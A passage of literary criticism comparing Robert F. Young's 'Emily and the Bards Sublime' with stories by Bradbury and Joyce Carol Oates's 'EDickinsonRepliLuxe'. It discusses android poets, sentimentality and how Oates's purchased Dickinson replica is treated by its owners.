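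Two admirers introduced posthumous selections of Young's work, but neither discusses "Emily and the Bards Sublime". Barry Malzberg, in Baen's *Introduction* (2001), describes men whose confrontations with nature, time or a giantess end in destruction or flight, and rarely in healing. The android stories of 1957 and 1960 contain plenty of both destruction and flight, but Emily is a woman, and her story apparently ends more gently.

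John Pelan, who introduced the Ramble House selection in 2011, gives Young the warmest praise. He credits Young with making myths "with the voice of a poet" and blames his lack of awards on timing. In Young's busiest years, the Hugos went mostly to hard science fiction, which takes its science seriously, and to writers who had also published novels. Some fans were outraged when Robert Bloch won with a fantasy, "That Hell-Bound Train". Pelan had a commercial interest in praising Young, and he admits that he can't name one story of Young's that should have won. But his explanation fits "Emily" fairly well, because readers who wanted to know how an engineer would build an android Tennyson were probably reading *Astounding*.

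### The Bradbury comparison

The fullest response to "Emily" itself comes from the blogger who retold its plot in 2020. The post, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, July 1956*, likens the story to two by Bradbury, "Usher II" and "Tyrannosaurus Rex", for its nostalgia, romance and dislike of bureaucrats.

In "Usher II" (1950), a rich man on Mars rebuilds Poe's House of Usher and fills it with robots. He invites the sort of officials who burned Poe's books, and they die in ways taken from Poe's stories. One lets his host chain him to a wall and brick him in because he has never read "The Cask of Amontillado". In "Tyrannosaurus Rex" (1962), a model animator gives a film dinosaur the face of the bullying producer who hired him, and gets away with it when the producer's lawyer passes it off as a tribute.

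All three stories set someone who loves an art against a philistine with power over it. But "Usher II" is a massacre, which makes it closer to "Your Ghost Will Walk...", where an android kills the philistine and ignorance is also fatal. "Tyrannosaurus Rex" is probably closer to "Emily", which also ends gently in the blogger's account.

Bradbury came closer to Emily's problem in "I Sing the Body Electric!" (1969), in which a widower's children get a made-to-order electric grandmother. She tells the family that if paying attention is love, she is love. The museum's androids, which the blogger found "very limited", can't be defended that way because they attend only to their cues.

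### Is "Emily" sentimental?

"Emily" could easily be called sentimental, if that means asking for more feeling than the subject deserves, because its heroine grieves over tape machines. Much of the story's emotion also comes from readers' existing affection for the poets. Anyone who likes Tennyson will flinch at the thought of him on a scrap heap, however Young writes the scene. And readers of *F&SF* could enjoy feeling superior to the crowd in the Hall of Electric Appliances.

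Young wasn't the only writer to treat machines tenderly. The issue of *Galaxy* in which Budrys warned him about the fine line between emotion and the ludicrous also contained Roger Zelazny's "Devil Car". Its heroine, a custom-built armed car, deliberately misses the renegade car she is hunting because she finds him noble.

The best defence of "Emily" against the charge of sentimentality is that the androids respond to her so little. A mawkish writer would have had the Tennyson android say even one word of his own to her, and nothing in the blogger's account suggests that he does. Young keeps the androids dim and has Emily love them anyway, so a reader can think her foolish. He was less careful in 1960, when he had Isolde sing the Liebestod for a dead slave trader.

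The blogger also quotes the *Encyclopedia of Fantasy*, which finds in many of Young's best stories a sentimental flavour "almost of Belatedness", roughly the feeling of having arrived after the great things are over. That feeling fits Emily's situation, because her poets are long dead and the public has stopped coming. A drier story might have been more respectable, but it would have had to leave that feeling out.

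### Buying Emily Dickinson

In Joyce Carol Oates's "EDickinsonRepliLuxe", a suburban married couple live with a replica of Emily Dickinson. VQR, a literary quarterly at the University of Virginia, printed the story, which is also one of five in Oates's collection *Wild Nights!* (Ecco, April 2008). Kirkus Reviews' *Wild Nights!* describes the stories as fictionalizations of the last days of five American writers. Celestial Timepiece's *Wild Nights!* (2020) lists the book as a finalist for the Shirley Jackson Award, a prize for horror and dark fantasy. No source connects Oates with Young. The shared name Emily isn't evidence of a link either, since Young gave it to the poets' keeper and Oates's replica takes it from Dickinson.

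Harold Krim, a tax lawyer, has been married to Madelyn for nine or possibly nineteen years. They visit a shop in a mall, where sample replicas of Freud and Babe Ruth stand in sleep mode. Federal law keeps the replicas small, forbids organic parts and sex organs, and confines them to the household. The shop can't sell Plath, Frost or Picasso because they are still protected by copyright. Madelyn hesitates over Whitman because she can't bring herself to say the word "gay". She settles on Dickinson, whose replica is twenty per cent off and about to go out of print. It runs from the age of thirty to fifty-five, when the poet died, and its owners can speed it up or run it backwards.

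The salesman explains that the Krims are buying a manikin with a computer program distilled from the original person, and that some customers demand their money back when they discover it isn't the actual individual. The Krims laugh, believing they are not such fools. He explains his product more thoroughly than the salesman at Androids, Inc. did, but the Krims listen no better than Wade did.

Madelyn wants a soul mate. Her grandmother gave her a volume of Dickinson when she was a child, she used to write poems herself, and she hopes that she and Dickinson will be sister poets. Harold wanted a vigorous male artist, but he gives in, partly because he hasn't seen his wife so happy for years and partly because a poet would be quiet and poems take up less room than canvases. Young's public has no use for poets, whereas the Krims think one will "elevate" them, and they prove more dangerous to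 the poet than indifference would have been.

### What the replica writes

Young's androids carry finished work by other people, but this Dickinson replica seems to write her own. Between baking bread and paring potatoes, she scribbles on scraps of paper and hides them in her apron. This matches the real Dickinson, who published only about ten poems in her lifetime and whose sister found most of the rest after she died. Madelyn can't bear to wait, so she creeps up behind the replica, switches her to sleep mode with the remote control and picks her pocket. The scrap she keeps reads "Why am—I— / Where am—I— / When am—I— / And—You?—". She looks for these lines in the collected poems and doesn't find them.

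Harold says that this isn't poetry but a sort of computer printout, with the words arranged to tease people. He has a point about the style, because dashes are the easiest part of Dickinson to imitate. The third line is harder to dismiss, because its question about *when* she is could not have come from a store of the old poems. Dickinson had no need to ask it, but it suits an android modeled on her at thirty, in 1860, who has come out of a packing crate into a house with a television.

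The replica can also recite Dickinson's poems. When Madelyn starts "Wild Nights! Wild Nights!" at dinner, the replica murmurs the next lines, much as Young's androids respond to a cue. More often she adapts Dickinson's lines. When Madelyn asks whether her own new poems are any good, the replica replies that truth won't do unless it is "Slant", using a famous line of Dickinson's to avoid answering. Madelyn suspects her, probably rightly, of laughing at them.

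Madelyn also assumes that the replica will produce Dickinson's known poems on schedule. She finds one that Dickinson wrote at thirty-four and works out that the replica won't write it for another four years. It's hard to say whether that would count as composing or reciting. Harold finds a verse about outgrowing love in his wife's drawer, in her handwriting, and concludes that she has caught "the scribbling disease". The verse is a real Dickinson poem, part of the old verse Madelyn has been copying out while the replica downstairs writes new lines.

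### The contract and the assault

Under the contract, the replica has no civil rights, no lawyer and no asylum outside her purchasers' home. They can't resell her, but they may return her, trade her in, have the company retool her, or destroy her. Unlike Young's androids, which change hands freely, Oates's replica must stay with two people, and the rule that keeps her in their home also keeps outsiders from seeing how they treat her.

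At first Harold insists that the replica is an "it", and corrects his wife when she forgets. By the summer he thinks of her as "her". He listens outside her door and hears sobs. One midnight in the autumn he goes in and tries to rape her, telling himself that he has paid for her and that the law can't punish him. He is disgusted to find that she has no sex organs, though he already knew this. He hits her, presses a pillow over her face and leaves. Madelyn finds her the next day with a dent in her face and a tear in her skin that doesn't bleed.

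Harold has less excuse than Wade had, because he has heard the replica cry. He enjoys the pleading in her voice, and he enjoys being called "Master". Dickinson addressed three surviving letters to an unidentified "Master", so the replica may only be repeating Dickinson's word, but Harold takes it as a plain description of their legal relationship. He wants to frighten her as he would a person and be blameless because she is property, and the contract lets him do this.

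Madelyn's wrongs are much smaller. Still, she is pleased that Emily belongs to her so completely, and her love of poetry doesn't stop her from switching off a guest to go through her pockets. Young's Emily never has this temptation in the same form, because the museum owns the poets and she has no right to dispose of Tennyson, even though she is devoted to him.

Young tells his readers that Betty and Bob are aware, but Oates never enters the replica's mind. Readers learn of the replica's sobs through Harold. Madelyn feels a warm breath on her cheek while the replica is supposedly switched off, but she may be imagining it because she badly wants her friend to be alive. The replica gives better evidence of awareness after the assault, when she begs for "Freedom" and asks Madelyn to use the remote control to accelerate her. Neither of the Krims wanted to hear this, and Madelyn can't think how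 the replica knows about the control's settings. Acceleration would presumably carry the replica quickly to fifty-five, where her program stops, so the freedom she asks for looks like death.

The Washington Times (2008) observes that living with the Emily replica doesn't prepare the Krims for her wish to be free. Only Madelyn hears the wish. She thinks Emily was made for the Krims and couldn't exist without them, but she doesn't say so. She kneels, takes Emily's hand and tells her they must think.

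The Minnesota Star Tribune's review *Dark Emily, Edgar, Mark, Henry & Ernest* (2008) recommended a cynical mood for reading the collection, and Broad Street Review called Oates's stage version of the Krims' story a surreal black comedy in the style of the playwright Edward Albee. Both descriptions suit the scenes in the shop and at the dinner table, but they fit Madelyn's last scene less well, since she seems to give up her house and her marriage for a machine that looked down on her poems.

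Harold comes home that night to a dark house and finds his wife gone, along with the replica, her dresses and her trunk. Oates doesn't show what happened, and ends with the words she began with, "So lonely!" Madelyn may have granted the request, but then there would have been little reason to pack. If the two left together, they broke the contract. The remote control isn't where Harold thought he had put it, so Madelyn probably took it with her.
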